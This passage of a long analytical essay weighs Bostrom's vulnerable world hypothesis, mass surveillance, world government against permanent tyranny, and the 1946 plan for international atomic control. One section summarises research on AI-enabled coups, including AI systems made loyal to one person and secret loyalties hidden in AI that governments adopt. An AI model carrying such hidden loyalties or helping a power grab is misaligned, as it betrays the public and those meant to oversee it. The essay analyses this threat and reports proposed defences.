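Type 2a is closest to the real nuclear standoff. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had weapons that could survive a surprise attack, chiefly on submarines, so neither could safely strike first. If submarines had been easy to track, each side would have had a reason to strike before the other did. Bostrom adds a possible AI case, in which a leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose its lead to a more reckless competitor. Domestic policing would not help against either danger, because the governments themselves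 are the threat. He suggests that stronger domestic control might even make wars worse, since the bloodiest wars relied on states that were good at taxing and conscripting people.

Preventing the release of a single-release pathogen would require both powers. Every state would have to watch its own citizens, and some global body would have to deal with any state that refused. Bostrom writes that a country that refused because its constitution protects privacy would be "a delinquent member of the international community", comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it was otherwise well run.

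### Why not stop inventing, or change people?

The paper lists four theoretical ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technology, change people's motives, police them or govern the world better. Bostrom thinks the first two hold little promise. He writes that stopping technological development in general is unrealistic and could bring permanent stagnation, which he counts as an existential catastrophe. Thiel's charge that he wants to stop science is therefore the opposite of what the paper argues.

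Thiel also claims that the plan has to narrow people's views. This has some basis, since Bostrom's list includes a world without "a wide and recognizably human distribution of motives". But Bostrom argues that changing people's preferences would do little against Type 1 dangers unless somebody re-engineered human nature worldwide.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to devastate civilisation with some new weapon would reduce the risk by 5 to 10 per cent. These figures follow if nobody knows how many willing people it would take, and each tenfold step (one person, ten, a hundred and so on) is equally likely. Halving the number is a change of about 0.3 of a step, the base-10 logarithm of two. The risk therefore falls by about 10 per cent if the uncertainty covers three steps, and 5 per cent if it covers six.

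For Type 2b, Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a small share of their income but ruins civilisation if half the world does it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt half of humanity. Doubling people's altruism, so that it took 2 per cent to tempt them, would avert disaster only if the saving fell between the old threshold and the new one. Changing motives would help more where only a few people or governments hold the dangerous power. For example, a nuclear standoff would be much less alarming if the two sides felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

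A better version of Thiel's complaint is that surveillance would narrow people's views even if nobody intended it to. Bostrom concedes that people who believe everything they do is on the record might become "more guarded and blandly conventional".

### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very effective policing could look like. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "freedom officer", who may speak to the wearer, send a drone or call the police. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both people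 and software monitor the officers for abuse. Thiel's remark that a world state would have to monitor every keystroke accurately describes this scenario. Bostrom notes that the authorities would not need to break encryption, because they could see whatever people typed.

Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, the world could monitor everyone for less than 1 per cent of world output. He does not say how he measures output, but in 2019, when he published the figure, it was correct only at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Monitoring the world's 7.7 billion or so people would have cost about $1.08 trillion. That was 0.8 per cent of output at purchasing-power parity (roughly $135 trillion) but 1.2 per cent at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion). Output at market rates has since grown to something like $120 trillion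 and the population to about 8.3 billion, so the same $140 per person would now come to just under 1 per cent at market rates too.

Bostrom supposes the $140 figure and gives no breakdown of what the tags, data centres and staff would cost. That matters more than the difference between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent, which would hardly affect a decision to build the system. The staff, at least, look affordable. If the software flagged each person for one minute a day, 7.7 billion people would produce enough video to occupy about 16 million officers on eight-hour shifts. At $10,000 a year each, their wages would take about $21 of the $140. The $140 is also an average, and the burden would vary between countries. Where income is $700 a head, it is a fifth of what people earn, so richer countries would have to pay or leave gaps in the system.

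Bostrom thinks such a system could come about in two ways. People might drift into it because each new camera or app is convenient, or a danger might frighten states into building it quickly. He expects that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He also thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million would be 7,700 plotters worldwide, and at his ratio, locking them all up would mean also imprisoning 770,000 innocent people.

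Bostrom and Thiel similarly predict that terrified people would accept powers they now refuse. But Bostrom's forecast covers only people's consent, because the powers would go to each person's own state rather than to a global authority. It also depends on spectacular evidence of the danger. Where a danger gives no such warning, he writes, the will to act "may never materialize".

### Building the system before anyone needs it

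Bostrom argues that it could be fatal to wait until people are frightened enough to accept surveillance. Building a reliable system would take many years, but a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. For example, a biology laboratory could publish a result that looks harmless, and a week later a blogger could explain how anybody might use it to kill millions.

Bostrom also doubts that last-minute diplomacy would work. The superpowers feared nuclear annihilation for decades and spent well over $10 trillion on their arsenals, yet achieved only limited disarmament. Any agreement takes time to negotiate, and one country may change its mind while another is being persuaded. He does mention a success, the Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

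As a compromise, Bostrom proposes building the capacity for surveillance but leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", and quotes a warning from the writer Julian Sanchez that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too tempting for anyone who later wanted to misuse it. As safeguards, he suggests requiring permission from several independent bodies before the system could run, and letting each official see only what the job requires. He also argues that building the system carefully in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny, by preventing a worse system from being built in a crisis.

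That last argument assumes that a frightened government would respect the safeguards. It might instead remove them and switch the system on, which would be quicker than building its own. The timing argument starts from the possibility that a danger will arrive without warning, so the absence of visible danger can never count against building the system. Anyone who accepts the argument needs some other way to decide how much surveillance is too much.

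### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He says that it gives a reason for stronger policing and governance, that this reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and that he has left out most of the reasons against. He does not conclude that the world should build the Panopticon or a world government.

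Bostrom names several dangers of surveillance and global governance. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority leave dissenters no refuge. A world government would be a "single point of failure". If a bad ideology or a special interest captured it, the rulers might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way, and political progress would end. Thiel has much the same worry about a state that leaves nowhere outside its control.

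The authority the hypothesis would require is also narrower than a world government. It would have to prevent wars between great powers, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction and control the most dangerous technologies, but it could leave states to disagree about everything else. Bostrom suggests starting with smaller steps, namely background checks in some laboratories, better protection for whistleblowers, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that customers don't need their own synthesis machines.

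Readers could, however, understandably conclude that Bostrom recommends mass surveillance. He writes in the paper's summary that a general capacity to survive Type 1 inventions would require "a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Near the end, he writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be satisfactory if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. The governance need not be fully legitimate to work. Thiel would have a stronger case if he quoted that passage, because it describes something very like the unjust peace he warned about in Rome.

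The economist Robin Hanson, who admires Bostrom's work, objected that the 2018 draft of Bostrom's paper was one-sided. Bostrom had said little about the drawbacks of stronger governance, on the grounds that people already know them. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that anyone who searches the future for new benefits of governance should also search it for new harms. He also cited the lawyers' saying "bad cases make bad law" to warn against basing policy on extreme and unlikely scenarios, because it is very hard to weigh those that favour more governance against those that favour less.

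### Can anyone test the hypothesis?

Nielsen points out that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology that anyone might ever invent, and the danger of each depends on what else exists. Fire, for example, is much less of a threat in a city with fire engines and building codes. Even a cheap doomsday device would not prove the hypothesis, since it would show that disaster was possible but not that it had been almost inevitable. Nielsen still thinks evidence can make the hypothesis more or less plausible. He also proposes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis" that ruinous inventions are extremely unlikely even under the present world order, and suspects that many technologists assume this without arguing for it.

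The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the premise that "technological development continues" is ambiguous, and that the urn makes invention look random when people could direct it. He wants researchers to map possible technologies so they can identify the black balls and leave them in the urn. A good mechanic has a similar mental map of how a car's parts fit together, so he doesn't replace every part when the car breaks down.

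Bostrom is less committed to the random urn than this suggests, since he says the balls should have different textures that give some clue to their colour before anyone draws them. The map would also be dangerous, because the apocalyptic residual would want to read a reliable guide to the easiest ways of destroying civilisation. Somebody would have to keep it secret, and the thought experiment about Szilard shows how hard that is.

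The word "sufficiently" is also a problem, because the hypothesis doesn't specify how much policing or governance is enough to avoid disaster. Two people could both accept the hypothesis even if one wanted better checks in laboratories and the other wanted everyone to wear a camera around their neck.

### How many people want mass destruction?

The Substack essay *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom agrees, but thinks a few might be enough to cause one. He points to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and to al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

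The threat depends on how many people are both willing and able to attack. If one person in a million is willing and everybody is able, as with easy nukes, the world has thousands of potential attackers. If only one person in ten thousand has the skill, and skill is unrelated to willingness, the expected number is below one. The objection is therefore strong only for technologies that require rare expertise.

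Hanson asks for evidence that small groups are becoming more dangerous. He had seen many warnings about guns, germs, aircraft and hacking, but no data showing a rising trend. He cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could two thousand years ago. He also cites the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. Sandberg compared weapons and found that nuclear bombs and the AK-47 rifle had about the same lethality per dollar.

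These are good reasons not to speak of a steady rise, but they are less relevant to a sudden jump, which is what the hypothesis concerns. A graph of the cheapest way to destroy a city would have been flat until somebody discovered easy nukes. Hanson's figures also date from 2018, so they don't include any effects of newer tools in biology or AI.

Ćirković suggests that a global surveillance state might produce some of the people it was trying to catch, because totalitarian rule radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence about terrorists, but if harsh policing creates even a few more people who want everyone dead, catching all of them will be harder than Bostrom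 allows for.

### Defence as an alternative to control

Bostrom's other proposal, differential technological development, would require much less power. It means slowing down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up the ones that protect people. Even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, the order matters. For example, a vaccine is more useful if it is ready before an epidemic. Bostrom advises against work on using lasers to enrich uranium, since slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for making nuclear bombs easier to build. He favours work on air filters, disease monitoring and ways of detecting secret weapons programmes. But he thinks this approach mainly delays the danger. It fails if some weapon stays much easier to build than the defence against it.

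Others, including Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, think defence can do more. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, explains his version, "d/acc", as decentralised, democratic and differential defensive acceleration. It differs from Bostrom's proposal in being decentralised. CryptoRank quotes Buterin as wanting defensive technology that does not rely on "handing over more power to centralized authorities". CryptoNewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse* reports that he offers d/acc as a direct answer to the vulnerable world hypothesis.

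The writer Maxwell Tabarrok goes further and argues for faster progress in general. If every dangerous invention has an antidote, then having more people inventing at once makes the antidote more likely to arrive in time. Inventing faster also shortens the wait between the two. If a new pathogen would arrive in year 10 and its vaccine in year 20, doubling everybody's speed would move them to years 5 and 10, shrinking the gap from ten years to five.

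The weakness in this argument is that a vaccine protects nobody until people take it. If manufacture and delivery take five years however fast the scientists work, the gap in the example shrinks only from fifteen years to ten. Attackers have the easier task, since they may need to release a pathogen only once, while defenders have to reach billions of people. Bostrom could add that a Type 1 invention is defined as one that devastates civilisation by default in the world as it is, so anyone who expects vaccines to cope is denying that the pathogen would be a black ball. That is correct by definition, but Tabarrok and Buterin could still argue that black balls are rarer than Bostrom fears.

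Tabarrok also doubts that a global authority would use its powers as intended. States could already end wasteful farm subsidies, but they mostly keep them because organised interests benefit. A world government would face the same pressures, and to stay in power it might develop the weapons it forbade to everyone else. Bostrom himself mentions that the global body could keep a nuclear arsenal in case a state tried to break out. He writes much more about what an effective authority could do than about why its officials would do it.

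Defence has its own political problem, because nobody earns much by protecting everyone. Nielsen says that neither Bostrom nor Buterin has solved this. He suggests a tax on harms from AI, modelled on a carbon tax. He also asks whether there might be "provably beneficial surveillance", a system that detects catastrophic plots and comes with very strong guarantees of liberty. He is encouraged that existing surveillance agencies mostly have little outside oversight and no competition, so there are obvious improvements that nobody has tried. This is only a research question so far, and Nielsen says he would be extremely hesitant to accept Bostrom's version.

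Defensive technology may reduce the need for global authority, but Buterin, one of its keenest supporters, still relies on some central control. According to Coinlive, his 2025 essay also proposes legal liability for those who build, deploy and use AI, and a mechanism for a global "soft pause" on AI at the level of industrial hardware. Someone would have to be able to trigger that pause everywhere.

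### What Bostrom has said since

In later interviews, Bostrom has sounded less like an advocate of control than his critics expect. In *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution recorded after his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, he said he chose the name "freedom tag" to emphasise how Orwellian the tag was. He said his instinct is to side with individuals who "stick it to the man", but on reflection he is closer to agnostic about whether pervasive surveillance would make the future better or worse. He could imagine a benign form, like a village in which everyone knows who the cheats are. If there is a black ball, he thought it would most likely come from something AI makes possible before superintelligence arrives, such as a tool for designing biological weapons.

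Bostrom has also grown more worried about too much fear. He told Florence Read of UnHerd in November 2023 that people should be somewhat more concerned about AI than they were, but that too much alarm might lead to a permanent ban, which "could be very bad". He would rather have advanced AI before radical advances in biotechnology, since an AI that went well could help with the later dangers. People who worry about a global authority warn that it would bring stagnation. Thiel accuses Bostrom of wanting that stagnation, but Bostrom cites the risk of it as a reason for restraint in raising alarm.

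By early 2026, Bostrom judged that AI and biotechnology were "still at least a little bit off" from being able to destroy civilisation (Gulan Media, *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, 2026). Asked about rivalry between the great powers, he favoured more cooperation. He gave the mild example of Chinese investors buying shares in American AI companies and Americans buying shares in Chinese ones, so that each side would gain from the other's success. In May the journalist Steven Levy asked him about a newer paper. According to Levy's *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*, the paper argues that a small chance of AI killing everyone might be worth taking, because advanced AI might free people from death.

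## Weighing catastrophe against permanent tyranny

The balance step is a choice between gambles, because people must decide before they can know which outcome they will get, with or without a global authority.

Call the chance of catastrophe p without the authority and p′ with it. Call the chance of permanent tyranny q without it and q′ with it, and let C and T be the losses from catastrophe and tyranny. The authority lowers the expected loss if

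(p − p′)C > (q′ − q)T

Suppose a global authority would cut the chance of catastrophe over the next century from 10% to 4% but raise the chance of permanent tyranny from 1% to 6%. Because it would lower the first risk by six percentage points and raise the second by five, it is worth having only if permanent tyranny is less than 1.2 times as bad as catastrophe.

Changing one number at a time shows how fragile that answer is:

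| Change to the example | Tyranny must be less than this many times as bad as catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.2 |
| p is 20%, not 10% | 3.2 |
| p is 5%, not 10% | 0.2 |
| p′ is 8%, not 4% | 0.4 |
| q is 4%, not 1% | 3 |
| q′ is 2%, not 6% | 6 |
| q′ is 16%, not 6% | 0.4 |

The 10% for p has some support. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe this century from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values. *The Time of Perils* (2025) cites his figure for all risks together, which is about one in six. That figure shouldn't go into the formula unadjusted, because Ord counts a lasting dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so tyranny would appear on both sides of the comparison.

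There is much less evidence for the figure for q′, since no world authority has ever existed. Reasonable people could put it at 2% or 16%, and that difference alone changes the answer by a factor of fifteen.

### How bad, and for how long?

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". If that value is exactly zero, tyranny and extinction are equally bad, and the authority in the example narrowly passes. If life under the regime is worse than no life at all, T could exceed 1.2 times C, in which case the authority fails.

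According to the EA Forum, Ord also divides dystopias into those that nobody wants, those that some of the people living in them want, and those that most of them want. Permanent tyranny is the second kind, which Ord calls an enforced dystopia. The risk of the first kind can be an argument for a global authority. For example, states might be stuck in a ruinous arms race that each would leave if the others did, and a body that could bind them all would let them all stop.

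The calculation changes substantially if tyrannies tend to collapse. Suppose humanity could otherwise expect 10,000 more good years, and that years under tyranny are worth nothing. A tyranny that ended after a century, with the survivors able to carry on, would then destroy one hundredth as much value as extinction. The authority would be worth having even if it made that century of tyranny certain, because it would add a loss of about 1% of C and prevent a loss of 6% of C.

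Many people would refuse that deal. Nearly all of C belongs to people who do not exist yet, while everyone alive and their children would live under the tyranny. The result also depends on the catastrophe being extinction. If it were instead the smaller devastation in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, from which humanity could recover, a century of tyranny might well be the greater loss.

The comparison depends heavily on whether a world tyranny would eventually fall, and even a small share that lasted would affect the result. If nine tyrannies in ten fell after a century and the tenth never did, the average loss would be about 11% of the loss from a permanent one. The authority in the example would then pass unless permanent tyranny was more than eleven times as bad as extinction.

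### Why past totalitarian regimes ended

The economist Bryan Caplan addressed that question in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Ćirković (2008). He uses "totalitarian" for regimes that tried to remake human nature by force, chiefly Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Maoist China. Such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last long.

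The Nazis lost power only through military defeat. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and Caplan thinks he could have ruled for life with a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their systems softened under their successors. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers. By 1985 the Soviet leadership was running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years and appointed Mikhail Gorbachev, who lost control of his reforms. In China, Deng Xiaoping turned towards markets soon after Mao's death.

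Both regimes were very secure while millions of their people starved, so bad economic results don't explain the change. Caplan thinks new leaders became unwilling to keep accepting such suffering, mostly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide that comparison by cutting itself off, as North Korea has, but then it falls behind its rivals and may become weak enough for them to overthrow.

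A world regime would escape this dilemma, because it would have no freer neighbours. Caplan adds that stagnation would probably help it, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid dangerous change". In that case stagnation would be a drawback of the authority and also one of the reasons it became permanent.

The evidence for this is thin, as Caplan says. The collapses of the Soviet-bloc regimes were so interconnected that he counts them as roughly one observation. Stalin's heirs also had a reason unrelated to the West for softening the system. He had killed many of their colleagues, and they wanted to be safe. The inner circle of a world tyranny would also want to be safe from its ruler.

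Technology could solve the succession problem. Caplan thinks better surveillance of the public would add little, since jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep people afraid in the later Soviet Union. The threat to the regime comes from secret sceptics inside the ruling party. Brain scans or genetic tests might keep them out, and drugs might make people docile. If medicine could keep a dictator healthy forever, the regime would not need a successor.

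### Caplan's probabilities

Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate falls to 3% if genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate but parents stay free to choose for themselves, and rises to 10% if governments regulate the screening extensively. The number of countries changes his estimate far more. He puts the chance at 0.1% if that number doesn't fall and 25% if it falls to one.

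Those last two figures would raise the risk of tyranny in the formula by 24.9 percentage points. The authority in the example lowers the risk of catastrophe by six points, so it would be worth having only if tyranny was less than a quarter as bad as catastrophe. But Caplan's figures cover a thousand years, while the example covers a hundred. Over ten centuries, a 10% risk per century adds up to 65%, and a 4% risk to 34%. The authority therefore removes nearly 32 points of risk over the longer period, and the threshold rises to about 1.3, almost where it started. Caplan's numbers count heavily against world government only if one thinks the risk of catastrophe is low or short-lived.

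His estimates also don't quite fit his text. He writes that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If that means a chance above 50%, his 25% would give an overall risk above 12%, not 5%. The 5% figure implies that the chance of a single world state is at most about one in five.

More than a decade before Thiel's lectures, Caplan warned that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the rationale for world government and so lead to totalitarianism. In a 2008 Econlib post, he wrote that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause, and that it wasn't clear that AI was more dangerous to his readers than air travel. He added that he had never lost a night's sleep over totalitarianism either. He disagrees with Bostrom largely about the probability of catastrophe, and his comparison of AI to air travel is less convincing now than it was in 2008.

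In correspondence that Caplan reports in a note, Bostrom replied that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan agrees that any world government would begin democratically, but he worries about what it would become, since people could no longer look to a free country outside it.

### AI supporters who never waver

Recent work on AI makes the succession problem look easier to solve than it did in 2008. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a regime can't be sure its human supporters will stay loyal, but could much more easily make AI supporters loyal for good. A dictator whose police and army were machines would have few secret sceptics to fear. Advanced AI might also let people make commitments that nobody could later undo, so the constitution of a global government with no competitors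 could last an extremely long time.

Anyone who thinks AI could make a tyranny permanent should also take seriously the possibility that founders could use it to permanently limit an authority's powers or bind the authority to a closing date.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Secret police can't frighten a machine into confessing or obeying. Autonomous systems may develop in ways a regime can't predict or punish, and citizens who lose their jobs to them will be angry. The prediction is plausible if rulers fail to control their AI, but much less plausible if they succeed. And if they fail, the tyranny may end in the catastrophe that the global authority was meant to prevent.

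Democracies can also have AI systems that enable authoritarianism. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares such systems under different kinds of regime and finds that their main features, such as centralised personal data and gaps in oversight, do not depend on the kind of regime. The systems also do not have to be very accurate or advanced. A world authority that began as a democracy could therefore acquire the tools of repression well before anyone abolished its elections.

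### Kant's soulless despotism

Kant feared a world state for reasons close to Caplan's. In the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace* (1795), he prefers many independent states, even at the risk of war, to a single power ruling them all. He thinks laws weaken as the territory grows, leading to a "soulless despotism" that stifles the seeds of good and then falls into anarchy.

A despotism that collapses into anarchy isn't permanent, so Kant's prediction is a reason to raise q′ only if the despotism lasts long enough to count. Otherwise, it is a reason to lower T. But a worldwide collapse among people who know how to build nuclear weapons could itself be the catastrophe, which would raise p′.

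In *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, Fang (2024) finds two reasons in Kant to expect a world state to be more despotic than an ordinary one. First, a king with rivals has to leave trade and industry some freedom because he needs their wealth to compete, and freer commerce helps people to become enlightened. A world ruler would have no rivals and so would lack this incentive. Second, world affairs are so remote from daily life that people would lose interest in debating them. The first reason is stronger, since it concerns what rulers gain from freedom, and a world constitution could not supply a foreign rival. The second is weaker because people already argue every day about wars on other continents, though Ilya Somin's paper for the Cato Institute warns that voters would understand even less about what a world government does than they do about a national one.

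Kleingeld (2006), in *Kant's Theory of Peace*, reads Kant differently and argues that he kept a world republic as the ultimate ideal but saw a voluntary league as the only way to reach it. On this reading, a state that already has laws is unlike a person in the state of nature, and forcing it into a federation would violate its citizens' autonomy. How a world government forms therefore matters a great deal. Fang replies that a state's origins don't determine how it governs, and that Kant thought most states began in violence.

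### Can a federation check itself?

Supporters of a world federation can also borrow from Kant, who says that even "a race of devils" could set up a working state, if they were intelligent, by arranging their selfish interests to check one another. Federalists want levels of government to check one another in the same way. Yunker (2015), in *New Thinking on an Old Dream*, accepts that most people reject world government mainly because they fear tyranny, but argues that a limited federation would greatly reduce that danger.

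The political scientist Mathias Koenig-Archibugi gives the fullest modern version in *The Universal Republic* (2024). His "universal republic" would be a democracy with its own taxes and means of enforcement, but national and local governments would make most decisions, and the constitution would stop the centre from taking their powers. He also tests whether such a democracy would survive. He trained a statistical model on the economic, cultural and social features of most countries over 120 years to predict how long democracy lasts, then applied it to the whole world as if it were one country. According to his article for Democracy Without Borders, a world democracy would be about as likely to survive as democracy in the average country that has been democratic at some time since 1900.

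This is useful evidence against the claim that the world is too unequal or too diverse for democracy. It is much weaker evidence about permanent tyranny, because every country in the data had other countries around it. Kant, Caplan and Thiel worry about what happens when there are none. The average is also not that reassuring, because it includes democracies that broke down. Germans lost theirs in 1933, and foreign armies made it possible for West Germans to have another, but a world state would have no foreign armies to do this.

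A narrow mandate is the other federal safeguard, but how well it works depends on the subject. Caplan points out that a world environmental agency with enough power to reach its goals would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, because environmental rules affect the whole economy. A body that only guarded uranium would have far less excuse to expand. AI is probably closer to the environment than to uranium, since people use it in almost every kind of work, though a body that licensed only the largest systems could stay out of most of that work.

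The hardest question for a federation is who keeps the weapons. Koenig-Archibugi quotes Kant's remark that no single state in a world republic would have the forces to fight it. If so, member states can't resist a centre that turns tyrannical unless many of them act together. If they keep enough force to resist, they may also be able to defy a ban on whatever the authority exists to control. A federation can compromise between protecting its members from tyranny and enforcing the ban, but it can't fully do both.

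### One government, one mistake

Even a well-meaning world government could destroy everyone by accident or in a fit of madness. In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson, the economist who criticised Bostrom's paper, imagines a person whose mood changes every month and who dies if it ever turns suicidal. To live 83 years, that person needs a thousand safe months in a row. Hanson argues that governments have moods too, and that a world government would have to avoid a fatal one forever. When one of many powers ruins itself, others take its place and resources. Hanson's tentative best guess is that this risk is the largest obstacle humanity has yet to face.

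Bostrom's "single point of failure" is the same worry, and its strength depends on whether the damage spreads. Suppose ten governments each have an independent 10% chance of making a ruinous mistake in a century. If each can ruin only itself, the chance that all ten are ruined is one in ten billion, compared with 10% for a single world government with the same risk of error. If any one of them can ruin everybody, the chance that everybody is ruined rises to 65%, and the single government is much safer. Hanson's argument is therefore strong for bad economic policy but weak for a pathogen that kills billions after one release.

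One commenter on the post objected that governments are built to resist passing moods. A new idea has to stay popular through several elections before it controls a legislature, so a sudden turn to self-destruction is less likely than Hanson suggests. This resistance protects against a slow change of policy, but does little to stop one official who can launch a missile.

Hanson doubts that today's forms of government could manage a whole world for long. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, he worries more about a competent world government run by futarchy, his proposal to choose policies through betting markets on whether they will achieve agreed goals. Such a government might be very good at preventing rivals if it were told to preserve itself. A body able to find every hidden laboratory could also find every hidden opponent, so the designs that lower p′ most are likely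 to raise q′ as well. An incompetent authority would be easier to remove but would do little to prevent catastrophe. Changing one number at a time in the formula can therefore mislead.

### Tyranny without a global authority

In the example, the chance of permanent tyranny without an authority was only 1%. Some researchers think AI could make it much higher, because a company or a single state might seize lasting power without a treaty or world body.

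*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes how AI could help a few people seize a country. Anyone attempting this today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals can stop the attempt. Once AI systems can do those people's work, a very small group might manage without them. A head of state could staff the army and the ministries with AI loyal to one person rather than to the law. Someone at an AI company could hide a secret loyalty in systems that the government later adopts. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan the takeover and attack computer networks.

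So far, companies have shown that they can put pressure on governments, which falls far short of replacing them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen recall that when Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Google threatened to withdraw its search engine and Facebook restricted Australian news outlets until the two sides reached an agreement.

A coup in one country would also not create a world tyranny unless that country could dominate the rest. Caplan thought it highly implausible that the first to make a breakthrough in AI could keep a monopoly long enough to do this. Koenig-Archibugi rules out unification by force because nine countries have nuclear weapons. Both arguments are weaker if AI speeds up its own development, because a lead of a few months might then grow, and might even produce a defence against nuclear missiles. 80,000 Hours, in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*,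 still considers it not particularly likely that a regime will lock itself in through AI, given the technical difficulties and the resistance it would meet.

If this danger is real, a global authority might reduce the risk of tyranny as well as add to it. Suppose the chance of an AI-enabled world tyranny is 5% without an authority. International inspectors would halve that chance, but the authority would add a 3% risk of its own, so the total risk of tyranny would rise from 5% to 5.5%. With the same six-point cut in the risk of catastrophe, the authority would be worth having unless tyranny was more than twelve times as bad as catastrophe.

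The risk of tyranny depends heavily on the authority's design. Inspectors who watch many separate AI projects make it harder for any one project to seize power. An authority that gathered the most capable AI into a single project of its own would make seizing power easier, because whoever captured that project would face no rival with comparable AI.

Some of the best protections against coups don't require a global authority. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers build AI to refuse to help with coups, that auditors check it for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most capable systems. National legislatures could require these measures by ordinary law. They would be just as useful inside a global authority, where a coup would be hardest to reverse.

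## The 1946 plan to put atomic energy under international control

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, officially offered to give them up if every country let an international authority control the dangerous parts of the atomic industry, beginning with the uranium mines. This is probably the closest a leading power has come to proposing a global authority. The offer came less than a year after Hiroshima, when fear of the bomb was fresh, and it had failed by early 1947.

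American and British leaders had been hearing similar ideas since 1944. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) begins with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating before an arms race began. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, proposed a staged plan in which United Nations (UN) inspectors would gradually gain access to atomic plants and the United States would finally convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Stalin agreed in December to a UN Atomic Energy Commission to study the problem, and the General Assembly set it up in January 1946. The Americans then needed a detailed plan to put before it.

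### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

The Secretary of State, James Byrnes, gave the job of drafting a plan to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which passed it to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government agency that built dams and sold electricity. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and executives from a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric. Historians call the result the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

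The consultants first tried to make inspection work. After seven weeks, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that a ban on atomic weapons enforced only by inspectors offered no prospect of security. The main problem was that a country needs mostly the same mines, plants and reactors for atomic power as for bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what the owners of legal factories meant to do with the product.

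Inspection would also be an enormous job. A single diffusion plant, which separates the kind of uranium that bombs need, would require about 300 inspectors. They would have to question employees of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably even students, were working. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also doubted that good scientists would want a job catching cheats, and compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined prohibition squads. Inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fall behind, and could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

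The consultants worried even more about rivalry. If each country ran its own atomic industry, each would suspect the others of preparing to make bombs, and so would have a reason to start a secret programme. On this view, an inspection treaty would help cause the cheating it was meant to detect.

### An authority that owned the mines

Barnard and colleagues proposed to take all dangerous atomic work away from individual countries and give it to an Atomic Development Authority under the UN. The Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and do all research on atomic explosives. The plan relied on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium is useful for bombs only to someone who already has a fair amount of uranium.

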